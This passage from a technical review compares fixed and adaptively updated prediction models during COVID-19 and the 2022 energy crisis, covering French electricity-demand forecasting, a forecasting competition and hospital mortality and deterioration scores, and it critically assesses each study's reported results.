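Obst and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which can change the curves as well as their multipliers. It starts from the old coefficients and moves them in small steps in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the new data. They stopped after 50 to 100 steps, which keeps the result close to the old model. Only the coefficients on past demand changed noticeably. The one for Mondays fell sharply and the one for Saturdays rose, as one would expect once the days had become alike. Fine-tuning, too, requires someone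 to mark the break by deciding which data count as new.

### What the French test found

The table shows average errors in per cent. A dash means that before the lockdown the method either did not exist or was identical to another one.

| Method | 1 September – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Fixed model, corrected for recent errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
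| Constant state | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Constant state, marked break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Changing state | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Changing state, marked break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Mixture without the Saturday forecast | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Mixture with the Saturday forecast | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

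In the first month, the fixed model had an error of 4.83%, and the changing state with a marked break had an error of 2.73%, which is 2.10 percentage points lower. Automatic updating alone reduced the error by 1.17 points, to 3.66%. Marking the break reduced it by another 0.93 points.

However, this split depends on the order in which the two changes are added. Starting from the constant state, updating improves the result by only 0.02 points, marking the break then adds 2.02, and letting the state change as well adds just 0.06. Marking the break has no effect unless the model updates, and updating does almost nothing if the gain is 1/3,000. In March 2020 the filter had no signal to give eight years of data less weight, and a person could supply one in a single line of code.

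Part of the 1.17-point improvement could be achieved without changing the additive model. When Obst and colleagues added a standard correction based on the model's recent errors, its error fell from 4.83 to 4.28 per cent. The model with the changing state had an error 0.62 points lower than this corrected static model.

Marking the break made less difference in the second period. The model with a changing state had an error of 1.89 per cent without the marked break and 1.62 per cent with it, against 3.12 per cent for the fixed model. Even a slow filter adapts eventually, so human intervention was most valuable in the first weeks.

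None of the updating methods reduced the error much in the first two days. Over 16 and 17 March, the fixed model had a root-mean-square error (a measure that gives extra weight to large errors) of 3,005 megawatts (MW), compared with 2,674 MW for the changing state with a marked break. The lower figure also relied on hindsight, because Obst and colleagues marked the break at 16 March, when behaviour had already changed, although the lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March. Someone running the model live would have had to notice the change at once to get the same result.

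### Italy and the Saturday forecast

Italy locked down a week before France, so a French model could be prepared before any French lockdown data existed. Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French coefficients. They left out the effect of the time of year, which differs too much between countries.

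On the first two days this method had an error of 1,984 MW, a third below the fixed model's. Over the first month its average error was 4.11 per cent, still better than the fixed model but much worse than the methods that had by then learned from French data. From mid-April its error was 6.09 per cent, nearly twice the fixed model's 3.12 per cent, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. Fine-tuning the Italian version on French data as well avoided this loss of accuracy, with errors of 2.81 per cent over the first month and 1.72 per cent from mid-April. The Italian data was therefore useful for a few days, provided that French data soon replaced it.

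An even cruder forecast ran the fixed model as if every day were a Saturday. By itself, it did worse than the ordinary fixed model. But most of the other forecasts were too high in the first weeks and this one was too low, so averaging them cancelled part of the error. Obst and colleagues combined the forecasts, weighting each by its recent performance. Adding the Saturday forecast lowered the mixture's error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent, the best result in the test. Without it, the mixture did worse than the best single model.

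The software set the weights, but people supplied the date of the break, the comparison with Italy and the idea about Saturdays. The 2.54 per cent figure is a good result for adaptive software used by experts who understood what was happening. Later, when other models had caught up, the Saturday forecast made the mixture slightly worse (1.49 per cent instead of 1.44).

The fixed model's error of 4.83 per cent also overstates how badly France was forecasting at the time. Obst and colleagues mention that errors of around 5 per cent in the first weeks forced experts to correct the model's forecasts, but they do not report how accurate the corrected forecasts were. Their test therefore compares adaptive models with a fixed model running alone, whereas the utility had experts correcting its fixed model. It is unknown whether automatic updating would have been more accurate than that combination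 or would mainly have saved the experts some work.

The test also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so that other researchers could reproduce it with open data. The comparison between methods is still fair, but errors in live use would have been larger. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load*, ran a similar adaptive model on real weather forecasts. Its root-mean-square error for 2023 ranged from 1,112 to 1,251 MW, depending on the weather forecast.

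Finally, the test measured only accuracy, using an average percentage error that counts overestimates and underestimates of demand equally. An overestimate mostly wastes money, while an underestimate can leave too little generation. Nearly all the models overestimated demand when the lockdown began, which was expensive but probably less dangerous than underestimating it.

### Why refitting did almost nothing in New York

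A study of New York City seems to contradict the French results. Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested how well three common types of model forecast demand a day ahead. They compared the original models with versions updated on new observations, and with versions that had a correction based on mobility data (people's movements, as recorded by their mobile phones). The table gives the average percentage errors for 2020.

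| Model | Before 21 March | 21 March – 30 June | Updated | With mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10 | 8.63 | 8.73 | 5.25 |
| Random forest | 2.84 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 6.15 |
| Support vector machine | 4.54 | 10.79 | 10.69 | 6.84 |

Updating changed the errors by at most 0.1 points, and it increased the neural network's errors. Mobility data lowered errors by two to four points.

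The most likely explanation is that the updates gave too little weight to the new data. Ruan and colleagues began their comparison on 21 March, two weeks after New York's emergency order. In a three-year history, two weeks are little more than 1 per cent of the data. Refitting on all the data is close to what the constant-state filter does, and in France that filter improved on the fixed model by only 0.02 points. The large French gains came from methods that gave more weight to recent days and adjusted only a few numbers. Ruan and colleagues do not report how much weight their updates gave to new data, so this explanation is an inference.

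The mobility correction was also partly a form of adaptation. Ruan and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to the errors that the models had made during the pandemic, so it learned from new outcomes with very few parameters, much as the multipliers did in France. Similar corrections based on electricity prices instead of mobility lowered the three models' errors by 1.6 to 3.5 points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come just from learning that the old forecasts were too high. But mobility data did better than prices for all three models, so it probably did add information.

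A later test on French demand supports this reading. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, fitted several models on data from 2012 to 2018 and tested them from January 2019 to January 2021. For the lockdown of 17 March to 11 May 2020, they found these root-mean-square errors for daily demand:

| Method | Error in lockdown (MW) |
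|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 3,201 |
| Large pretrained model that rereads the whole history every day | 2,944 |
| The same, with an index of government restrictions | 1,133 |
| Corrections at many speeds, without the index | 1,086 |

Retraining the model on all the data each day helped little, as in New York. Adding the index, which researchers at Oxford compiled from government policies, reduced the error by more than 60 per cent. The index works somewhat like a marked break, since it lets the model tell lockdown days from ordinary ones.

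The method in the last row did about as well with no such signal. It leaves seven forecasting models unchanged and learns corrections to their combined forecast at 16 speeds in parallel. The fastest correction relies mainly on the last 20 days or so, and the slowest never discounts older data. The method then automatically shifts weight towards the corrections that have recently worked well. In hindsight, the best memory length was about 44 days during the lockdown and about 1,000 days before it, so no single speed would have suited both periods.

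This is the best evidence that automatic adaptation can largely replace a marked break. Wang and colleagues chose their settings using only data from 2018, which guards against tuning the method to the pandemic. But they designed the method years after the pandemic, knowing what kind of shock it would face. On two other datasets, where the underlying models all made nearly the same errors, the gain was below 0.5 per cent.

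### A competition after the first shock

Backtests let researchers try many methods and report the ones that worked. A 2021 competition held by IEEE DataPort, a data-sharing service for engineers, limited this freedom. Entrants had to forecast a city's hourly electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*). They submitted one forecast a day for 30 days and received the latest demand figures after each submission. The city was anonymous and the rules banned outside data, so entrants could not use mobility figures or an index of restrictions.

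The organisers also entered a simple benchmark, which repeated demand from the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). According to Farrokhabadi's leaderboard in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the winners had an average error of 10.84 MW, or about 1 per cent of the average demand of roughly 1,100 MW. The next two entries had errors of 11.85 and 11.89 MW, and the benchmark had an error of 15.52 MW. Ten of the 20 teams that finished did worse than the benchmark, even though its rule stayed the same and only its inputs were updated.

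All the top teams retrained or updated their models on recent data, and three of the best four combined several models. Ziel (2021) explains the third-placed method in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. Ziel trained each type of model on eight windows, from the last 28 days to the last 1,123, and automatically weighted the forecasts by recent performance. For one day in February, the five models selected included two trained on about three years of data and one trained on less than three months. Long windows help with rare events and yearly patterns, while short ones follow recent behaviour.

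The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), describe their method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They applied the Kalman filter to four types of model: an autoregressive model (which uses only past demand), a linear model, an additive model and a small neural network. They updated only the last layer of the network. The table shows average errors in MW over the 30 days. All versions, including the fixed ones, have a correction for recent errors.

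| Adaptation | Autoregressive | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Constant state | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Constant state, marked break | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Changing state | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Changing state, marked break | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Viking | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Faster changing state | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

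Viking is an extension of the Kalman filter that also estimates how fast the state is changing, so nobody has to supply a date. It did nearly as well as the "faster changing state", for which de Vilmarest and Goude set Q using data from 2020. The slower changing state, with Q set on data from before 2020, was worse for three of the four models. In one of these slower settings, the additive model's temperature effect could move fairly quickly, but three of the model's seven multipliers could not move at all, and nothing in the years before the pandemic had suggested that they would need to.

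Marking a break, which had helped so much in France, made the forecasts worse in several cases here. De Vilmarest and Goude had placed the break at 1 March 2020, more than ten months before the test period. With a constant state, it raised the additive model's error from 17.0 to 28.4 MW. The constant-state filter adapts quickly just after a marked break but soon slows down again. By January 2021 it was giving the spring lockdown about as much weight as the previous week, and it had largely discarded the years before the pandemic. With a changing state, marking the break helped three of the four models. Anyone who marks a break therefore also needs a plan for the period after it.

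Adaptation made little difference to the autoregressive model because its inputs already reflected the change in demand. The model's error was 14.6 MW when fixed and 14.3 MW at best when adapted. Retraining a random forest every day on all the available data gave an error of 15.0 MW, hardly better than the benchmark.

The competition required a lot of human work. De Vilmarest and Goude built 72 candidate forecasts and selected a subset by testing it on the previous month. Ziel identified public holidays by eye and chose 1 June 2020 as the start date for comparing models because the effects of the hard shutdown seemed to have faded by then.

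But more human work during the test did not help. De Vilmarest and Goude changed their procedure repeatedly over the 30 days. They removed two forecasts that contained a bug, added the simple benchmark for two days and dropped it again, and once relied on a single model because it had done well the week before. If they had kept their first procedure, including the bug, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. "We should have trusted the aggregation's robustness," they concluded. The difference is small, but it suggests that people helped most by contributing facts missing from the data, such as the date of a lockdown, and less by second-guessing the software based on a few recent days.

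The competition provides little evidence about the first days of a crisis, because the forecasts covered 18 January to 16 February 2021, when entrants already had months of pandemic data. Farrokhabadi and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how the methods would cope with a different shock or in another city, and that large mixtures take a lot of work to maintain. Thirty days were also too few to separate the teams in second to fifth place.

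### The energy crisis of 2022

In the autumn of 2022, high prices and a government campaign to save energy reduced French electricity demand. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, estimate that from 10 October to 1 March demand was 10.6 per cent lower than temperature and the calendar would predict. They tested similar methods on data from September 2022 to February 2023, which is a useful check because researchers had developed the methods before the energy crisis.

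The fixed additive model had an average error of 3.5 per cent, and the constant-state filter had 3.1. The changing-state filter had 1.9 and Viking 1.8, both without a marked break. Automatic updating was enough this time, probably because the change was slower. Demand moved to its new level over about five weeks and then stayed low for months, which suits a filter that needs a few weeks to catch up. The test also averages over half a year, so a bad first week would barely affect the result.

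Simple models with a Kalman filter remain competitive. Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) report in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* that one such model forecast French electricity demand better than neural networks and large pretrained models. They point out that a linear model takes little computation to update, while neural networks take a lot to retrain and are prone to catastrophic forgetting.

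Mobility data helped again in 2022. Doumèche and colleagues used records from the mobile network Orange to estimate how many people were at work, and this lowered the error of their best mixture from 1.8 to 1.6 per cent. The improvement is much smaller than in New York, presumably because the mixture was already following the change in demand. It may be smaller still in live use, because preparing the phone data takes a few days and the test did not include that delay.

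## Tests on past data: hospital prediction models

Hospital models had a harder task in 2020 than models of electricity demand. Outcomes were few and often arrived weeks late, and doctors kept changing the treatments whose results the models were predicting. Several research groups have since compared fixed and updated models by running them on old patient records in time order. These tests are all simulations in which no doctor or nurse acted on the updated scores, so the tests measure how accurate the scores would have been, but not whether patients would have done better.

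### Correcting a New York score

One of the most thorough comparisons is by Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*. They studied a score that Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, used at admission to estimate whether a patient with COVID-19 would survive the next 28 days. They fitted a version of it to 7,346 patients admitted to 11 hospitals between 2 March and 23 April 2020, then tested it on 25,677 patients admitted to the group's 12 hospitals over the following two years. For comparison, they built a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. All three models used six predictors, including age and blood tests of kidney function.

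Survival was 77.0 per cent among the early patients and 89.1 per cent among the later ones. The fixed score still ranked patients nearly as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.772 at a hospital held out from the first wave. But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.047 to 0.119. The later error, about 12 percentage points, was roughly equal to the rise in survival.

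To simulate updating, Levy and colleagues had a program check the calibration of the latest 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time. Whenever the error exceeded 0.03, the program updated the model. The two lightest methods are forms of recalibration:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Correcting the intercept means estimating a and leaving b at 1. Logistic recalibration estimates both a and b. The more extensive methods refit the model to the 2,000 patients, either with the same predictors or with predictors chosen again from all the candidates.

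| Method | New York score: calibration error | New York score: AUROC | Boosted trees: calibration error | Boosted trees: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Refit, same predictors | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Refit, predictors chosen again | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

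A single number could remove most of the error because the main change was in the overall death rate, which fell from 23.0 to 10.9 per cent. The odds of death therefore fell from 0.30 to 0.12, a factor of about 0.41. Multiplying every patient's odds by this factor lowers a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 29 per cent, and a risk of 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. This is the same as subtracting 0.89 from every patient's log-odds. The correction works whether the later patients were less ill or better treated, as long as the odds fell by a similar factor for all of them. Estimating b as well improved the result only slightly, which suggests that the factor was similar across patients.

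Correcting the intercept lowered the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.753 because the program changed the correction over time. Levy and colleagues calculated the AUROC over the whole two years, so some of the pairs it compares consist of two patients with different corrections, whose order could change. Patients scored with the same correction kept their order, because adding the same number to every patient's log-odds can't change it.

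Refitting brought no clear benefit here and sometimes made the models worse. When the program chose the predictors again, the boosted trees' AUROC fell from 0.762 to 0.736. A likely reason is that 2,000 patients with a death rate of 10.9 per cent include only about 220 deaths, a small number for choosing among dozens of candidate predictors. Levy and colleagues preferred logistic recalibration for their own score and intercept correction for the trees, partly because these methods need fewer patients.

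### How a 28-day outcome limits speed

The program could apply an update only after enough patients had been admitted and their 28-day outcomes were known. Over the two test years, the hospitals admitted an average of 36 patients with COVID-19 a day, so 2,000 patients took about 55 days to arrive. At that rate, the typical patient whose data went into an update had been admitted about eight weeks before it took effect.

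In the first wave, the hospitals admitted nearly 180 such patients a day, enough to fill the window in 11 days. Even so, a program started on 23 April 2020 could not have made its first correction before June, when the first wave in New York had largely passed. Updating of this kind can keep a score accurate over later waves, but it can't rescue the score in the first month of a crisis. (Levy and colleagues also tested a version that received outcomes immediately, and found that it made updating look better than it could be in practice.)

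They chose the window size and the threshold for updating by rerunning the simulation up to November 2021, so they had the benefit of hindsight for most of the test period. The gap between the fixed and updated versions is probably too large for hindsight to explain, but a hospital choosing its settings in April 2020 might have done somewhat worse.

### What better calibration is worth

Levy and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the patients a score correctly flags against the false alarms:

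net benefit = (true alarms − w × false alarms) / number of patients

The weight w is p/(1 − p), where p is the risk above which staff would act. If they act at a 20 per cent risk of death, w is 1/4, so finding one patient who would die is worth four false alarms. Suppose that 109 of 1,000 patients die. A score that overestimates risk might flag 90 of them along with 400 survivors. Its net benefit is (90 − 400/4)/1,000, or −0.01, which is worse than flagging nobody. After a correction, the score might flag 50 of the patients who die and 120 survivors, for a net benefit of 0.02. The corrected score misses 40 more of the patients who die but avoids 280 false alarms.

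The fixed models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, while the updated models mostly had a positive one. This is the study's best evidence that updating could reduce harm as well as error. But net benefit is a calculation that assumes staff act on every alarm and that a fixed number of false alarms is as bad as a missed death. Northwell's triage and palliative care teams used the original score, which may have influenced some of the outcomes in the data, but they did not use the corrected score.

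### Did other COVID-19 scores need updating?

The New York score was at a disadvantage because it was based on patients from the worst weeks of the pandemic. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* compared it with COPE, a Dutch score that also used data from the first wave. In the second wave, the New York score greatly overestimated deaths in both New York and the Netherlands, even though the version tested included a variable for calendar time. COPE did reasonably well in both places, with some overestimation in New York. COPE's developers had calibrated it to the death rate at the end of the first wave instead of the average over the whole wave. This one well-chosen manual correction therefore achieved much of what repeated updating is supposed to do.

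Some fixed models hardly deteriorated. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* tested two British scores on 76,588 patients in the second wave. Discrimination and calibration were similar to those in the first wave, although doctors by then routinely gave patients corticosteroids. In Mexico, *Prospective study using artificial neural networks for identification of high-risk COVID-19 patients* found that networks trained on early data could still identify high-risk patients in later waves without retraining.

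When fixed scores deteriorated, their probabilities usually lost more accuracy than their rankings. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* followed a model through three waves in Barcelona. AUROC was 0.837, 0.825 and 0.789, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The average predicted death rate rose from 18.1 to 23.5 per cent, while the actual rate stayed near 20 per cent. The best intercept differed significantly between waves, but the best slope (the b in the formula above) did not, which again favours a simple correction. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission* found that older versions of QCOVID, a British series of models, still ranked people well in the omicron wave, but warned that their absolute risks might need recalibration.

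The kind of error that matters depends on how the hospital or health service uses the score. If it has 1,000 doses of a drug and gives them to the 1,000 patients at highest risk, only the ranking matters. If it treats everyone whose risk exceeds 10 per cent, or adds up the risks to plan beds, it needs accurate probabilities.

### Monthly updating in six Dutch hospitals

In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022) tested updating on a task where the outcomes are known much sooner. Each day, their model predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 will go to intensive care or die unexpectedly within 24 hours. They had data on 3,514 admissions to six hospitals between February 2020 and May 2021. They fitted the fixed version, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), to patients admitted before 1 August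 2020 and tested it on those admitted later.

For the updated version, they refitted the forest for each hospital every month, using all the data so far from the other five hospitals. Each time, they then recalibrated its outputs on the hospital's own patients using isotonic regression. This method replaces the predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, while ensuring that a patient with a higher original prediction never gets a lower new one.

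The main measure was the part of the AUROC where at most a third of the cases without deterioration cause a false alarm, since staff would probably ignore a system with more false alarms. The updated model scored 0.82 (95 per cent interval 0.80–0.84) and the fixed one 0.81 (0.79–0.83). Updating improved calibration more visibly. The updated model had a calibration intercept of 0.03 (ideally 0) and a slope of 0.79 (ideally 1), so its predictions were right on average but still somewhat too extreme. The fixed model's calibration curve was further from the ideal, and its net benefit was lower.

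This agrees with the New York result that updating mainly corrects the predicted probabilities. But the updated model was also recalibrated for each hospital, and the fixed one wasn't, so some of the improvement may come from adjusting to differences between hospitals instead of changes over time. One of the six hospitals, for example, sent relatively few patients to intensive care, which Smit and colleagues suggest could explain why their model overestimated risk there.

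Choosing a suitable model made much more difference than updating it. The National Early Warning Score, which many hospitals use for all kinds of patients, reached only 0.72 on the same measure. Smit and colleagues traced most of the gap to one additional input, the ratio of a patient's blood oxygen level to the amount of oxygen supplied. The standard score records only whether a patient receives oxygen, so it treats a patient who needs 15 litres a minute the same as one who needs two, and updating the model could not recover the missing information.

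### When recalibration is not enough

Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks patients by risk, so it can't help much if some patients' risks change and others' don't. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors. For example, a model fitted in early 2020 has no input for vaccination, so it gives the same risk to vaccinated and unvaccinated patients who are otherwise identical.

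*Clinically Guided Adaptive Machine Learning Update Strategies for Predicting Severe COVID-19 Outcomes* (Ayvaci, Jacobi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger improvement in ranking than the New York and Dutch studies did. The study used data on 1.11 million American patients and tested boosted trees from March 2020 to November 2021. A single initial model had an average AUROC of 0.77. Periodic retraining raised this to 0.81, and retraining only when clinical knowledge suggested a reason gave 0.80. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on frequent updates, provided that people recognised when the disease or its context had changed. Existing illnesses and vital signs were the most important predictors at first, while location, demographics, earlier infection and vaccination mattered more later.

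Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) examined the same problem in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, using simulated patients, whose true risks are known. They compared no updating, correcting the baseline death rate, refitting to new data only, and a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method moves the old estimates towards the new data by an amount that depends on how much evidence the new data contain. When only the death rate changed, all the updating methods improved calibration and none improved the ranking much. When a new treatment spread through the population, refitting and the Bayesian method did better than correcting the baseline.

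But refitting often failed when data were scarce. In one scenario, doctors offered the new treatment based on patients' age and whether they had a particular illness, and a new group of patients arrived each quarter. Refitting was possible in only 5 per cent of the simulated datasets at first, and in 32 per cent two quarters later. The remaining datasets had too few events in some combinations of treatment and illness. The Bayesian method could still use them because it didn't have to estimate everything from scratch. In a scenario where nothing changed, updating the model made calibration slightly worse than leaving it alone.

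Two studies of emergency departments covered longer periods. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* fitted a model to data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on data from the next six years. Without retraining, the model had an average AUROC of 0.875. Retraining every half-year raised this to 0.893, and retraining every quarter did no better, at 0.892. Most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022.

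In the other study, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the fixed model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. The error in the predicted number of beds rose from 2.7 to 10.6 a day with the fixed model, but fell from 2.5 to 1.8 with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly. The inputs changed only modestly in the early years and more from January 2022 onwards. The study is good evidence for retraining, but mainly as a remedy for the slow changes after the pandemic's first shock.

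### Adapting to conditions that did not last

Tanner and colleagues also tested their methods on the records of a million British adults. The model predicted who would catch COVID-19 and die of it within 70 days. They fitted it to data from January to April 2020 and updated it every three months, each time testing it on the following three months. The table shows the number of actual deaths per predicted death (ideally 1), calculated from the calibration intercepts they report.

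| Test period | No update | Baseline corrected | Refitted | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August – October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| November 2020 – January 2021 | 1.75 | 23.6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| February – April 2021 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Correcting the baseline made the model much less accurate for the winter wave. The correction used data from August to October, when few people died of COVID-19, so the corrected model predicted only one death for every 24 that occurred. The model left unchanged since the first wave was much closer. The same problem arose in the electricity example, where a model that adapted late to a short shock was wrong when the shock began and again after it ended.

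Refitting and the Bayesian method did far better in the winter, probably in part because they had more information. From the first update on, Tanner and colleagues gave these two methods the recent number of cases in each region as an extra input, which a simple correction of the baseline can't use. But in the last period, after learning from the winter wave, both predicted three times as many deaths as occurred, and the model with no update was the best of the four.

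These results look very different from those in New York because the models predicted different outcomes. The chance of catching COVID-19 and dying of it depends on how widespread the virus is, which can change manyfold within weeks. The chance that a patient already in hospital will die changes more slowly, mostly with treatment, vaccination and new variants. Tanner and colleagues suggest that a model of deaths among people who had tested positive would have been less affected by the waves of infection. A correction based on two-month-old data may therefore work well for deaths among hospital patients but badly for the combined risk of infection and death.

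The Bayesian method also had a technical failure at its first update. The updated model's C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, was 0.76, while every other method had at least 0.92. Tanner and colleagues had taken the starting estimates from a model that let the death rate vary over time, but the updating method assumed a constant rate. The method recovered at the next update, but for three months a hospital that had installed the first update automatically would have ranked patients by risk less accurately than if it had kept the old model. The researchers warn against automating updates too far, since clinicians may notice changes before they appear in the data.

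### Precautions and retraining in Munich

A hospital might try to avoid the problem by building a more robust model before conditions change. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, tested this at a university hospital in Munich. They used software that automatically builds and tunes models to create 269 models for predicting death in hospital after surgery, based on 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and on 2,251 patients from April and May, when the hospital had postponed many planned operations.

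Only about 1 per cent of the patients died, so a model could have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms for each death it correctly predicted. Kagerbauer and colleagues therefore also measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. This area is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and random guessing scores about 0.01. On average, the area fell from 0.22 before the first wave to 0.07 during it, while AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.87.

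They then created another 380 models using three precautions, and none of them prevented the decline.

1. They gave older data less weight.
2. They trained only on data from June to December 2019.
3. They rescaled each numerical input to have the same average and spread.

Training only on data from late 2019 could hardly have helped, because those data also predated the pandemic. The resulting models performed slightly worse even before the pandemic, because they were trained on only 11,161 cases.

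The first precaution is harder to judge. Normally, a case given less weight has less influence on the fit. But according to the paper's description, Kagerbauer and colleagues multiplied the input values themselves by the weight, so a 60-year-old from halfway through the training period would have entered the model as a 30-year-old. If so, the result is weak evidence about the usual method.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. The first-wave test included only 22 deaths, and testing 269 similar models on the same 22 deaths does not make the sample larger. The models' precision-recall area also averaged only 0.12 on the validation cases from 2014 to 2019. The patients of early 2020 may have been unusually easy to predict, in which case the fall from 0.22 exaggerates the effect of the pandemic.

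Retraining after the break can make models worse, according to an earlier study of the same hospital by Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*. They trained boosted trees and a neural network on data up to March 2020, and a second version of each on data up to May 2020, which included the first wave. From June to September 2020, when the hospital's work was returning to normal, the retrained models did worse than the originals. AUROC was 0.907 instead of 0.931 for the trees, and 0.747 instead of 0.907 for the network. The area under the precision-recall curve was about a third as large for the trees (0.052 instead of 0.150) and about a quarter as large for the network. By the second wave, the two versions of the trees were nearly equal again.

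Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not retrain their models too early, because the changes may be temporary. They suggest running the old and new models side by side to compare their results. This is sensible advice, but their data only weakly support the reason they give. The retrained trees predicted 46 per cent of the deaths in those months, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 75 per cent, which corresponds to a sample of about 13 deaths. The old model's figure seems to be based on all 61 deaths in the period, so the two versions probably weren't tested on the same patients.

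First-wave patients also made up only about 2 per cent of the new training data, which seems too few to have made the models so much worse. The retrained network already performed worse in its initial validation, with an AUROC of 0.877 compared with 0.942 for the old one. The second training run may simply have produced a poorer network. The effect on a hospital would be the same whatever the cause, and running both versions in parallel would reveal it. Recalibration carries less of this risk because it involves no second training run.

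### An alarm that needs no outcomes

Because outcomes arrive late, a hospital might use changes in the model's predictions to decide when to update it. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested such a system on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model, a neural network for sequential data, estimates every day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

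The alarm works as follows.

1. Collect the model's predicted probabilities for a reference group of earlier patients.
2. Collect its predictions for patients from the latest 14 days.
3. Measure how much the two sets differ, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It compares how similar two predictions from the same set tend to be with how similar two predictions from different sets are.
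4. Raise an alarm if a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 tests.

The system repeats this every day with a new 14-day window. It doesn't need data on diagnoses or deaths, so it can detect a change within days. But updating the model still requires data on outcomes, so early detection shortens only part of the delay.

Subasri and colleagues compared three schedules for updating the model. One updated it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The other two updated it after an alarm, either on recent data only (the last 7 to 270 days) or on all the data so far. They also tried training the model on all cases, only on those it had predicted correctly, or only on patients it had predicted would die. Training on all cases worked best, which makes sense because a model trained only on its correct predictions can't learn from its mistakes.

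Updating after an alarm did better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data and updated every 120 days, which is slow for a system meant to respond to sudden shifts. Training for longer at each update led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues seem to have chosen these settings using the same 18 months of data they used to judge the results, so the advantage could be smaller in a new period.

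The paper reports that during the pandemic, updating after an alarm raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with a locked model. This figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored 0.56 at most, barely better than chance, while the same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The study supports the claim that updating helped, but gives no usable estimate of how much.

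The alarm detected no significant shift when Subasri and colleagues compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. When they compared 14-day windows, it did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that ran such a test only twice a year could therefore have missed the shift.

Smaller changes in laboratory practice also seriously reduced model performance. When one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the alarm detected no shift.

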